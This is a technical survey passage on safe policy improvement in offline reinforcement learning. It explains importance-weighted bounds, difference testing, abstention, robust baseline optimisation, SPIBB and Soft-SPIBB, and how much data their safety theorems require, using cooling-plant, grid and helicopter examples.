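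This bias can undermine a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee. Thomas warns that when the new policy is worse than the best behaviour policy, the bound may hold for the behaviour policy but not for the new one. If the baseline produced the logs, a bad replacement could then appear as good as the baseline. Thomas recommends the weighted estimator with the bootstrap only where an approximate bound is acceptable. For problems with a single decision, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) derived a lower bound that explicitly accounts for the bias and found it tighter than the main alternatives (*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*).

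Another approach is to predict the score and use importance weights only for the prediction error. If the engineer predicts 0.70 for every day, the estimate for a day is

0.70 + weight × (score − 0.70).

The weights average 1, so the estimate is unbiased even if the prediction is wrong, provided the prediction does not come from the test data. Under the assumptions above, the standard deviation falls from 0.38 to 0.11, and the normal approximation needs only about 90 days of data. Doubly robust estimators apply the same idea at every step, using predicted values for states and actions. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports experiments in which such an estimator, used with normal-approximation intervals, could lead to more reliable policy improvement than ordinary importance sampling.

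Subtracting a prediction does not tighten the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, because the range of possible values stays just as wide. It also removes a safeguard, because a bad day with a large weight now contributes a large negative number. If the log happens to contain no such days, the new controller will look better than it is.

Other methods don't multiply ratios. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) finds all the value functions consistent with the data at the chosen confidence level and takes the lowest performance that any of them implies. This guarantee requires the true value function to belong to the family of functions that the engineer chose. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with a learned model of the environment, so its bounds are approximate and an error in the model can bias them.

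### Testing the difference instead of a fixed number

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* treats the required performance level as exact, even when it is only an estimate of the baseline's performance. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by bounding the difference in performance between the candidate and the baseline. The estimates of their performance come from the same logs, so much of the error cancels.

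Suppose that each morning the plant chooses one of two settings by a coin flip, and that the old and new controllers would choose the same setting on 90% of days. Those days contribute exactly zero to the estimated difference between the controllers. With daily scores as before, the standard deviation per day is about 0.71 for an estimate of the new controller's performance and 0.45 for an estimate of the difference. Under a normal approximation, the engineer needs about 3,450 days of data for a half-width of 0.02 when comparing the new controller with a fixed 0.70, and about 1,350 when estimating the difference. The larger number excludes the data needed to learn the baseline's performance.

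The estimated difference between the two policies is less noisy than the estimate for the new policy alone only if the covariance of the two policies' estimates exceeds half the variance of the baseline's estimate. *Δ-OPE* (2024) examines this condition for recommendation systems. The logs in these systems often come from a randomised variant of the production policy, so the baseline's performance has to be estimated with weights too. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies difference estimation to sequences of decisions by estimating how much a new policy changes the frequency of visits to each state.

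Cho and colleagues study threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Only people with scores between the old cutoff and the new one contribute to the difference between the two policies. Their method, CSPI-MT, tests several cutoffs at once. It begins with the cutoff most likely to pass and adds others with larger estimated gains, as long as every predicted lower bound stays above zero. Neighbouring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so their errors are closely correlated. The method uses these correlations to set a joint confidence level, which gives tighter lower bounds than a correction that ignores them.

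In a simulation where the baseline was already the best policy, choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. All the methods with a safety test kept their error rates below the permitted level. When at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline, the 2015 procedure with a concentration inequality found none of them. At a 5% failure probability, the new methods passed a cutoff more than twice as often as the 2015 procedure with a t-test on two synthetic problems. On data from a French trial of job counselling, where the question was which ages to move from a private programme to a public one, they passed one about 50% more often. Because Cho and colleagues had adapted the 2015 procedure to test differences too, these gains come from less noisy estimates and a better choice of what to test. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it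 is exact only in the limit of infinite data.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses the same kind of test to decide how many responses a language model generates before a scoring function picks the best one. The method chooses more than one response only if a joint lower bound on the improvement is positive. Its guarantee is also asymptotic.

### Keeping the baseline's choice in doubtful cases

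These tests accept or reject a policy as a whole, so a candidate that is clearly better on hot afternoons can fail because the effect of its decisions on mild days is uncertain. For problems with one yes-or-no decision per case, *Policy Learning with Abstention* addresses this by building candidates that depart from the baseline only where the data are reasonably clear.

The algorithm divides the training data in half. It uses one half to find the policy with the highest estimated value and every policy it cannot clearly distinguish from that one. It then turns each of these near-best policies into an abstaining policy, which makes no choice wherever it disagrees with the top one. On the other half of the data, the algorithm picks the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value, crediting each abstention with the average result of the two actions plus a small bonus p that exists only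 in the calculation. With the bonus included, the shortfall against the best policy in the class shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases, instead of the usual 1/√n. Quadrupling the data therefore cuts the bound on the shortfall to about a quarter instead of a half.

The algorithm replaces every abstention with the baseline's choice so that the resulting policy can run. It repeats the process for several bonuses (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in the experiments). A larger bonus makes the candidate agree with the baseline more often, which makes the difference easier to estimate but limits the possible gain. The algorithm tests the candidates in order on separate data, each at a failure probability of δ/5, or 1% when δ is 5%. It returns the first candidate whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero, and keeps the baseline if there is none.

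The experiments compared the abstention method with the concentration-inequality and t-test versions of the 2015 procedure, and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. They varied the noise in the outcomes and the gap between the baseline and the best possible policy. With 1,000 or more observations, the abstention method found improvements most often, and the policies it accepted had the largest average gains. The simpler method was better only in small samples. Because the abstention method's lower bound relies on a normal approximation, it is useful evidence that its error rate stayed within the permitted 5%. The data were synthetic, and the experiments used the logging policy's true action probabilities. Each case also involved a single decision, so the results do not show how well the method would work with the 24 multiplied ratios of a day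 in the cooling plant.

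## Training a policy that copies the baseline where data are thin

A controller that makes 24 decisions a day can also keep the baseline's choice in doubtful cases and change only the rest. But each change affects which states come next. A different setpoint at noon may lead to afternoons that the old controller rarely produced, so the logs contain few examples of them. An engineer therefore can't judge the decisions one at a time. Petrik and colleagues instead make the comparison with the baseline the training objective, as *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) had already proposed.

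### Both policies in the same possible world

The engineer first estimates a model by counting how often each action led to each next state. For every state and action, a limit e caps the total error in the estimated transition probabilities. Suppose that in 60% of the logged cases where the controller lowered the setpoint at noon, the building was comfortable an hour later. With e = 0.2, the true probability may be anywhere between 50% and 70%. The uncertainty set contains every model that is within all of these limits.

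If the action appears N times in the logs for that state, Petrik and colleagues use the limit

e = √( (2/N) × ln( |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) ),

where |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limits hold for all states and actions at once. In a toy plant with five states and two actions, 400 logs of an action bring e down to about 0.21 at δ = 5%. With four logs or fewer, e is above 2, which is the largest difference two distributions can have, so the set allows any outcome at all.

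The method then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline:

maximise over policies the minimum, over models in the set, of [ performance(new) − performance(baseline) ].

The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every model, so the largest guaranteed gain cannot be negative. Therefore, if the set contains the true model, the chosen policy performs at least as well as the baseline, without any allowance for error.

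Both performances in the brackets are calculated under the same model, as in the earlier comparison of the milder and hotter building models. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in the first state, where the model is exact. Both policies then reach a second state, where they act alike and receive either +10 or −10, depending on which model is true. The new policy's total is 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The objective above gives the new policy a gain of 1, whereas a test comparing its worst case with the baseline's best case would compare −9 with 10 and reject it.

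Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the solution can fall short of the best possible policy. The shortfall is never larger than the baseline's own, and it is at most 2γR/(1 − γ)² times the sum of two average errors, one over the states that the best policy visits and one over the states that the baseline visits. The corresponding bound for a policy computed as if the estimated model were exact depends on the largest error in any state, so a single unlogged state can make that bound useless even if neither the best policy nor the baseline ever visits it.

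### A guarantee that needs a coin flip

When the model is known, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but this need not be true when the aim is a guaranteed gain over the baseline. Petrik and colleagues show this with a small problem that has two possible models, A and B. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 in both. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in model B, but in model A it leads to a choice between rewards of 2 and 3. The baseline takes action 1 and, if given the choice, takes the reward of 2.

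| Policy | Return in model A | Return in model B | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 1, then the option worth 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin flip between the two alternatives | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each alternative gains 1 in one model and nothing in the other, so neither guarantees an improvement. Choosing between them by coin flip gains 1/2 on average whichever model is true. An engineer who insists on a fixed rule must here either keep the baseline or accept a change with no guaranteed gain. Petrik and colleagues prove that no constant factor limits how much of the guaranteed gain an engineer can lose by insisting on a fixed rule.

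### Why the exact problem is intractable

Finding the worst model for a single policy is fairly easy, because an algorithm can work through the states and give each one the transition probabilities that lead to the least valuable next states. This method fails for the difference between two policies' returns, because the worst model must make the new policy do badly and the baseline do well under the same transition probabilities. Making a state's consequences worse lowers both returns by amounts that depend on how often each policy reaches that state, which in turn depends on the probabilities chosen for other states.

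Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and that even checking the guaranteed gain of one given policy is NP-hard. A fast method for either would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof translates each logical formula into a pair of policies. Each variable becomes a state whose uncertain transition represents true or false, and the worst-case difference between the policies reaches −2 exactly when some assignment of values makes the formula true.

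The problem becomes tractable if the engineer knows exactly what follows from the baseline's actions. The baseline's performance is then the same in every model, so only the new policy's worst case matters. Petrik and colleagues use this idea in an approximate algorithm that sets the error limit to zero for every action the baseline would take. They argue that these actions have plenty of data because the baseline usually produced the logs, and that errors in their transitions tend to affect both policies alike.

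On a grid of 36 states that represents customers using a website, the approximation reliably improved on the baseline, and its advantage over the other methods was greatest when samples were few. A policy that treated the estimated model as exact could be much worse than the baseline. A random policy had gathered the samples, so the argument that the baseline's actions have the most data did not apply. The good results therefore suggest that the approximation can tolerate some error in the estimates for the baseline's actions. In a second problem about buying and selling electricity with a battery, the approximation did best in most cases, but the results are averages of only five runs.

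Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, setting its errors to zero means treating the whole model as exact. A baseline that follows fixed rules, however, produces no data on other actions. The approximation is therefore most useful with such a baseline when those data come from another source. Even then, it has no proof of safety unless the baseline's transitions are actually known.

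Later work kept the objective but changed how to solve it. *ARMOR* (2022) considers all models in a chosen class that fit the logs almost as well as the best-fitting one, and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across these models. It assumes that the class contains the true model. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for a known range of settings, a policy trained this way performs no worse than the baseline, even if a different policy collected the data.

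### Copying the baseline below a count threshold

Laroche and colleagues avoid the search for a worst-case model. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), looks for the policy that performs best in the estimated model, but it may change the baseline only where the logs contain enough examples. The user sets a count threshold, N∧, and the algorithm then works as follows:

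1. It counts how often each action appears in each state, and estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards from the logs.
2. It marks an action as rare in a state if its count there is below N∧.
3. Starting from the baseline, it computes the value Q of every action in every state, assuming that the estimated model is exact and that the current policy makes all later decisions.
4. In each state, it gives every rare action exactly its baseline probability. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest Q among those that are not rare.
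5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Training uses ordinary policy iteration with the added constraint that the policy must copy the baseline's probabilities for actions that are rare in the data. The constraint adds very little computation. Laroche and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the policy that performs best in the estimated model among those that meet the constraint.

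They also tested a variant in which a rare action's probability may go down but not up. It takes the actions in order of estimated value. A rare action receives at most its baseline probability, and the first action that is not rare receives everything left over. With a threshold of 20, the two versions make the following choices in a state with three actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
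|---|---|---|---|
| Times logged | 40 | 25 | 3 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| SPIBB | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Action 3 has only three logged samples, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.2 and moves the other 0.8 to action 2. The variant also takes the 0.2 away from action 3, because that action's estimated value is low.

Suppose this were the only decision and the estimates for the other two actions were correct, and let v be the true value of action 3. The baseline is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.2v = 0.92 + 0.2v, and the SPIBB policy is worth 1.12 + 0.2v, so SPIBB gains 0.20 whatever v is. The variant is always worth 1.4, so it gains 0.46 if v is the estimated 0.1 but loses 0.12 if v is 3 and the three logged cases were unusually bad. This is why the variant has no safety theorem. If the three logged cases had instead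 been unusually good and produced an estimate of 3, an unconstrained algorithm would take action 3 every time, while SPIBB and the variant would still give it a probability of 0.2.

SPIBB can change the action probabilities in a state only if at least two actions there reach the threshold. If only one does, the other actions keep their baseline probabilities, so that action must keep its own too. In a plant that has always run on fixed rules, the logs contain only one action per state, so SPIBB returns the old controller unchanged. The variant does the same, because it cannot raise the probability of an unlogged action above the baseline's zero.

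The threshold is also abrupt. If it is set at 20, an action logged 19 times keeps its baseline probability however high its estimated value, while the algorithm treats the estimate for an action logged 20 times as exact.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds that apply when an engineer has to estimate the baseline's action probabilities from the logs. In the state above, the estimate for action 3 would be 3/68, or about 0.04, so SPIBB would copy 0.04 instead of 0.2.

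### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy performs no worse than the baseline minus the slack

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ) − G,

where V is the largest possible size of a return and G is the improvement over the baseline that the estimated model predicts. The first term allows for error in the model. A higher threshold makes this term smaller, but it also makes more actions rare, which leaves less room for improvement and so reduces G.

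Applying the corresponding theorem of Petrik and colleagues to the whole estimated model would require enough logs of every action in every state. Laroche and colleagues note that in all their experiments some action had so few logs that its error limit was 2, which made the theorem's bound trivial. SPIBB replaces the lowest count in the logs with a threshold the user chooses.

The proof removes rare actions from the choices by grouping decisions into long actions. Each long action starts with a frequently logged action and continues with any rare actions that the baseline would take, until the policy next chooses a frequently logged one. Each long action was therefore logged at least N∧ times, because its first action was. A policy that chooses freely among long actions corresponds to a policy that copies the baseline on rare ones, so the constrained problem becomes an unconstrained one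 with enough data for every choice.

Let ε be the square root in the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated rewards and transitions of every long action are within ε of the true ones, with rewards measured relative to the largest possible reward. For any policy that follows the copying rule, including the baseline, the estimated performance is then within 2εV/(1 − γ) of the true performance. In the worst case, the estimate is too high by this amount for the new policy and too low by the same amount for the baseline, a total error of 4εV/(1 − γ). Subtracting the predicted improvement G from this total gives the slack.

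This last step adds the two errors as if the model could be wrong in opposite directions for the two policies. The proof therefore does not use the fact that both policies are compared in the same environment, so the slack may be larger than necessary. Laroche and colleagues also suspect that the limit on each policy's error could be halved, but have not proved it.

The theorem requires the baseline to have generated the logs, because the long actions include stretches of its behaviour. The data for the three-action state above probably violate this requirement, with some coming from another controller. Over 68 visits, the baseline would take action 3 about 14 times on average, and three times or fewer in only about one log in 4,000.

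For a fixed V, the slack grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which measures how many steps ahead matter. SPIBB uses a model, so it avoids the exponential growth in required data that limits importance weighting, but it needs a finite set of states and the Markov assumption.

The bound is very loose. With a threshold of 20, it allows a loss larger than any possible in the problems on which Laroche and colleagues tested the algorithm, so the evidence that low thresholds are safe comes from the experiments. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* says that guarantees of this kind need substantial data and presents SPIBB as the practical alternative.

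### Results in a small grid

The first test was a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent travels from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The baseline's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6.

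Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of logs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 10,000 journeys, and trained a policy on each set with every method. They reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, or 1,000 runs. The second figure is useful for a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee because the overall average can be good even when a few policies are very bad.

An algorithm that treated the estimated model as exact improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very bad, sometimes even with large logs. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that they appear only once or twice in thousands of journeys. If the only logged attempt to move left slipped to the right, the estimated model contains a "left" action that always moves right, and the algorithm may plan a route that relies on it. More data do not remove this problem quickly, because larger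 logs also contain new actions recorded only once.

The variant of SPIBB beat the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. SPIBB did slightly worse than the variant, and fell slightly below the baseline when the threshold was low and the logs contained only 10 journeys. With a threshold of 20, both were safe and came close to the best possible policy on large logs. Higher thresholds made them more cautious. *More for Less* (2023) later repeated the grid experiment with a newer method that began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB, so some of SPIBB's caution was unnecessary.

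Among the competing methods, the policy trained for the worst model in the uncertainty set stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal. Another method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely logged actions, had one of the best averages with the penalty set to 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved almost as if there were no penalty, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. Even at 0.003, some runs on small logs were catastrophic. High-Confidence Policy Improvement, the test-based procedure by Thomas and colleagues, was nearly safe but fell well short of the best policy, even though its allowed failure probability was set at 90%.

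This comparison is somewhat unfair to the worst-case and penalty methods. In their original form, both end with a safety test that returns the baseline if the new policy fails. The new policies failed every time, so Laroche and colleagues reported their results without the test. With the test, both methods would always have returned the baseline, so they would never have done worse than it or improved on it.

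### Logs from a random policy

Laroche and colleagues then repeated the grid experiment with logs from a policy that chose all four directions with equal probability. This broke the theorem's assumption that the baseline produced the data. Both versions of SPIBB still outperformed the other methods, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the logs held at most 20 journeys.

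Random data made the problem easier for the algorithm that treats the model as exact, because no action was especially rare. That algorithm became safe with 100 journeys. SPIBB also did slightly better than its variant. Laroche and colleagues explain that the variant had previously benefited from the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. When a good baseline collects the data, an action with few logs is often a poor one, so removing its probability usually helps. The variant loses this advantage with random data, where an action's count is unrelated to its quality.

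### Weak and strong baselines

The grid has only one baseline, so Laroche and colleagues also generated random problems with four actions, each of which could lead to any of four next states. These problems had 50 states according to the paper's main text, but 25 according to its appendix. They set each baseline's quality on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible one.

When the baseline was weak (0.1 on this scale), SPIBB was too cautious. Almost any sensible policy is better than such a baseline, so copying it mostly preserves bad choices. The penalty method and the algorithm that treated the model as exact had the best averages and were also the safest. SPIBB caught up only on the larger logs.

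When the baseline was strong, at 0.9, a new policy could do only slightly better than it but could do much worse. The variant had the highest average, followed by the penalty method and then SPIBB. Laroche and colleagues judged only SPIBB and its variant to be safe in the worst 1% of runs. The variant was slightly unsafe when the threshold was very low, but raising the threshold fixed this and still allowed some improvement.

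"Safe" is approximate here. Laroche and colleagues score results relative to the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and they still regard −0.5, a loss of half that gap, as good. If a random policy scores 0.20 and the best policy 0.60, a strong baseline scores 0.56 and −0.5 corresponds to 0.54. That loss is the most an owner with a slack of 0.02 would accept. They add that their theorem predicts such losses, but at these thresholds the theorem would also allow much larger ones, so the agreement is weak support for the theory.

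### A helicopter and a neural network

Counting works only if states recur. In a problem with continuous positions and speeds, almost every state is new, so Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. For each logged step, the network's training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. To compute that value, the method keeps the baseline's probabilities for rare actions and gives the remaining probability to the other action with the highest estimated value. In a problem with a finite number of states, these targets lead to the same values as the model-based algorithm.

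The helicopter experiment used a pseudo-count to decide which actions were rare. The pseudo-count adds up the similarity between the current state and each logged state in which the same action was taken. Similarity is 1 minus the distance between the two states, or zero if the distance is above 1. The flying area is 1 unit wide, so two logged states half that width away, at the same speed, count as much as one from exactly the same place. A pseudo-count of 10 can therefore be much weaker evidence than 10 real repetitions, and the safety theorem does not cover pseudo-counts.

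The helicopter has nine actions, which apply thrust along two axes. It receives up to 10 points for leaving the area near a target corner, and −1 if it exceeds the speed limit. The baseline was a partly trained network with some randomness added to its actions. Laroche and colleagues generated 20 sets of logs at each of three sizes (10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 steps) and trained 15 networks on each set, giving 300 runs per size and threshold.

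An ordinary DQN was much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst 10% of its runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average with thresholds of 1 or more, but the worst 10% of its runs beat the baseline only with thresholds of 8 or more. A lower threshold could therefore improve the average but still leave an owner with a controller worse than the baseline.

Some of the variation came from the training itself. In a preliminary experiment with a single set of logs, ordinary DQN produced very different policies when only its random starting point changed, while SPIBB gave stable results with thresholds of 4 or more. The 300 runs are also less informative than they seem because 15 runs share each set of logs, so one unlucky set could account for half of the worst 30 runs. Twenty sets are also too few to check a failure probability of 5%.

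Laroche and colleagues also varied the random noise in the helicopter's movement, using logs of 10,000 steps. As the noise decreased, the baseline quickly became better, so SPIBB had less room to improve on it. With more noise, flying accurately to the target became harder for every policy, but SPIBB still improved on the baseline.

The safe thresholds came from running the trained policies in the simulator. An engineer with only a fixed set of logs cannot do this, and the experiments provide no rule for choosing the threshold in advance. A threshold of 10 was enough for the helicopter but not for the grid with 20 random journeys. The helicopter policy also needs the logs after deployment, because it computes a new pseudo-count for every state it encounters, and the time this takes grows linearly with the size of the logs.

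## How much data the proofs require

An engineer can calculate SPIBB's count threshold from the safety theorem by fixing the slack and the failure probability, then solving for the threshold. Suppose a problem the size of the 5 × 5 grid has 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between −1 and 1, and its owner accepts a slack of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%.

### The price of a slack of 0.1

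An engineer who optimises the estimated model without copying the baseline anywhere needs enough logs of every action in every state. Laroche and colleagues give the required number, which *More for Less* restates as

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ).

The fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million. With 100 state-action pairs, even perfectly balanced logs would need 820 million decisions. A plant that makes one decision an hour would take about 94,000 years to produce them. Real logs are less balanced. If the baseline spends 4% of its time in some state and takes some action there 1% of the time, collecting 8.2 million examples of that pair would take about 20 billion decisions.

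The slack and the discount factor affect N most. Accepting a slack of 0.2 would cut N to a quarter, while a discount factor of 0.99 would multiply it by 25. The failure probability is inside the logarithm, so lowering it from 5% to 0.1% raises N by only 15%.

SPIBB needs enough logs only for the pairs whose probabilities it changes. But the error term in its theorem is twice as large, so the threshold for the same slack is four times as high, about 33 million. (This leaves out the predicted improvement G, which the engineer learns only after training.) At the threshold of 20 used in the grid experiments, the error term is

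(4 / 0.05) × √( (2/20) × 25.6 ) ≈ 128.

No two policies in this problem can differ in performance by more than 2, and the error term drops below 2 only at a threshold of about 82,000. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at a threshold of 20, and an engineer who uses that threshold on a cooling plant is assuming that the plant resembles the simulated test problems.

### Fewer outcomes per action

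The factor 2^|X| contributes 17.3 of the logarithm's value of 25.6. This factor allows for an action that could lead to any of the 25 states, and its contribution grows in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* changes the proof to replace this factor.

Suppose an action can lead to state A, B, C or D. The proof replaces this single random draw with a series of yes-or-no draws: A or not, then B or not, then C or D. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the original probabilities, so every policy keeps its performance. Each draw has two outcomes, so 2² replaces 2^|X|. The proof must also cover the intermediate steps as states, so the logarithm becomes ln(8|X|²|A|²/δ), or about 14.3 in the example. The larger model is used only in the proof, and SPIBB itself runs unchanged.

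Two-outcome draws also allow a tighter error limit. The general inequality used so far covers distributions with any number of outcomes. For a single yes-or-no probability, *More for Less* instead computes an interval from a beta distribution, the Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior. This requires even less data, but the guarantee depends partly on that prior.

The formulas give the following requirements for a slack of 0.1, a failure probability of 5% and four actions:

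| Method | Logs per pair, 25 states | Logs per pair, 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimisation (all pairs) | 8.2 million | 25 million |
| SPIBB (changed pairs only) | 33 million | 101 million |
| SPIBB with two-outcome proof | 18 million | 22 million |
| SPIBB with beta intervals | 13 million | 17 million |

With four actions, the two-outcome proof needs less data than the original if there are at least seven states. *More for Less* says it needs 10 times less data for around a hundred states, although the paper's formula gives a factor of about 5. The paper also says that even this reduced requirement is infeasible in practice.

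Its experiments therefore started from an ordinary SPIBB threshold, calculated the slack it guarantees, and found the lower threshold that guarantees the same slack under the new proof. In the 25-state example, a threshold of 12 replaces one of 20. Lower thresholds let SPIBB change more of the policy, which is why the method needed about half as much data in the grid. But both thresholds guarantee only that the loss is below about 128, so the equal guarantees aren't evidence that 12 is as safe as 20. The evidence for that comes from 1,000 simulated runs at each dataset size, including the averages of the worst 1%.

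### Changing uncertain actions a little

SPIBB either changes an action's probability freely or leaves it alone. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a gradual version called Soft-SPIBB. Every action in a state has an error limit e, which shrinks with the square root of its count, and every state has an error budget ε. The new policy must satisfy

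Σ e(s, a) × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε,

where the sum is over the actions in the state. A change to a rarely logged action uses up the budget faster than the same change to a common one. SPIBB is the special case in which e is infinite for rare actions and ε/2 for all others.

In the earlier three-action example, the baseline probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the counts 40, 25 and 3, and the estimated values 1.0, 1.4 and 0.1. If e is 1/√N, the error limits are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.58. The fast version of Soft-SPIBB moves probability from action 3, which has the lowest value, to action 2, which has the largest gain per unit of error. Each unit moved uses 0.20 + 0.58 = 0.78 of the error budget, so a budget of 0.1 allows a move of 0.13. The new probabilities are 0.50, 0.43 and 0.07, compared with 0, 0.8 and 0.2 under SPIBB.

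Nadjahi and colleagues offered two safety theorems. The first limits the loss to εV/(1 − γ), but it requires the new policy's choices in every state to be at least as good on average as the baseline's, if the baseline makes all later decisions. Soft-SPIBB meets this requirement if it updates the policy once, but may not if it keeps iterating. The second theorem was meant to cover the full algorithm. It assumes that uncertainty does not grow much from one step to the next. Specifically, the average error limit at the next step must be at most κ times the current one, with κ below 1/γ.

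### Why the second theorem fails

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple problems. If an action has been logged 100 times and leads to four states with equal probability, each of those states has about 25 visits. The error limit is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, so it doubles at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows it to grow by at most 5%. With n equally likely next states, the limit grows by a factor of at least √n, however large the logs are, so two next states break the assumption at any discount factor above 0.71.

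The assumption often fails outside the counterexample too. Scholl and colleagues checked it on the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, and for discount factors above 0.6 they found no baseline and dataset for which it held throughout. The theorem would have been very weak even if the assumption had held. At a discount factor of 0.95, the loss it allows includes a term of 15,600εV, even with κ = 1.

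This refutes the proof of safety but does not show that Soft-SPIBB produces bad policies. In experiments by Scholl and colleagues, its fast version did slightly better than the repaired one.

The repair adds the first theorem's requirement as a second constraint on every update and changes how the algorithm checks that requirement. Nadjahi and colleagues had applied Hoeffding's inequality to action values computed from the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues did not see how to justify this, so they apply the inequality to the average of the returns observed after each action instead. This is valid if the returns are independent, but returns from overlapping stretches of the same episode are not.

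The repaired theorem allows a loss of εG/(1 − γ), where G is now the largest possible size of a return. In the 25-state example, limiting this loss to 0.1 requires ε = 0.005. To shift 1% of probability between two equally logged actions, the algorithm then needs about 265 samples of each. Shifting 10% requires about 26,500, and a complete switch requires 2.65 million. The guarantee is therefore meaningful at sample counts that a real log might reach, but only for very small changes.

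### The repaired algorithm with and without a useful guarantee

Scholl and colleagues ran 10,000 trials on each of two benchmarks: random 50-state problems with a strong baseline, and Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more reward the closer it drifts to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. They also tested a heuristic that, like the variant of SPIBB, counts only increases in probability against the budget. The heuristic had the best average and the best worst-1% results of the SPIBB family on both benchmarks, while the two original SPIBB algorithms came last. Methods that subtract a penalty from uncertain values had higher averages but did worse in the worst 1% when data were scarce.

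These runs show how well the algorithms perform when an engineer can tune them in a simulator. They do not test the guarantee, because the tuned settings for the repaired algorithm included δ = 1, which allows the algorithm to fail every time.

A second experiment on Wet Chicken used settings at which the guarantee is informative. Returns range from 0 to 80, the baseline scores 29.5, and Scholl and colleagues accepted a loss of 8. They ruled out SPIBB because they calculated that it would need a threshold of 1.83 million, though their formula gives 2.07 million at the stated failure probability of 5%.

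The experiment compared two versions of the repaired algorithm with DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action's value and avoids actions whose values are uncertain. The first version computes error limits from counts alone. The second also uses the variance of the observed returns, as the truncated bound on importance-weighted returns does. The table gives the average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

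| Logged steps | Repaired, counts only | Repaired, with variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The lower bound for both repaired versions was 21.5 at every size. No run of any method fell below its bound, which suggests the bounds are still too cautious. DUIPI did best on large logs, and its bound was close to its actual performance. But it ignores correlations between estimates and treats the values as normally distributed, so its bound is approximate. A plant that makes one decision an hour would need 114 years to log a million, and Wet Chicken has only 25 states and five actions.

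### Pooling data from similar situations

Engineers often know things about a system that aren't in the logs, such as that a pump is equally likely to fail whichever chillers are running, even if nobody knows the probability. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses such knowledge to combine counts. If moving left has the same chance of slipping in 25 cells of a grid, eight attempts in each cell provide 200 attempts for estimating that chance in all of them. The SPIBB proof still applies because the combined logs are repetitions of the same random experiment. The method combines counts for two actions only if all their outcome probabilities match, and the engineer must specify these matches in advance. More data will not correct a mistaken match.

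A second technique removes actions before using any data. It calculates the best and worst return that could follow each action, using only the rewards and the possible transitions. If the best case for one action is worse than the worst case for another, no optimal policy would choose the first, so the number of times it appears in the data no longer matters.

Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions saved about as much data where it applied, but in three of the five test problems the method found none to remove. A more thorough search for removable actions took six hours to examine one action in the grid and could not remove it.

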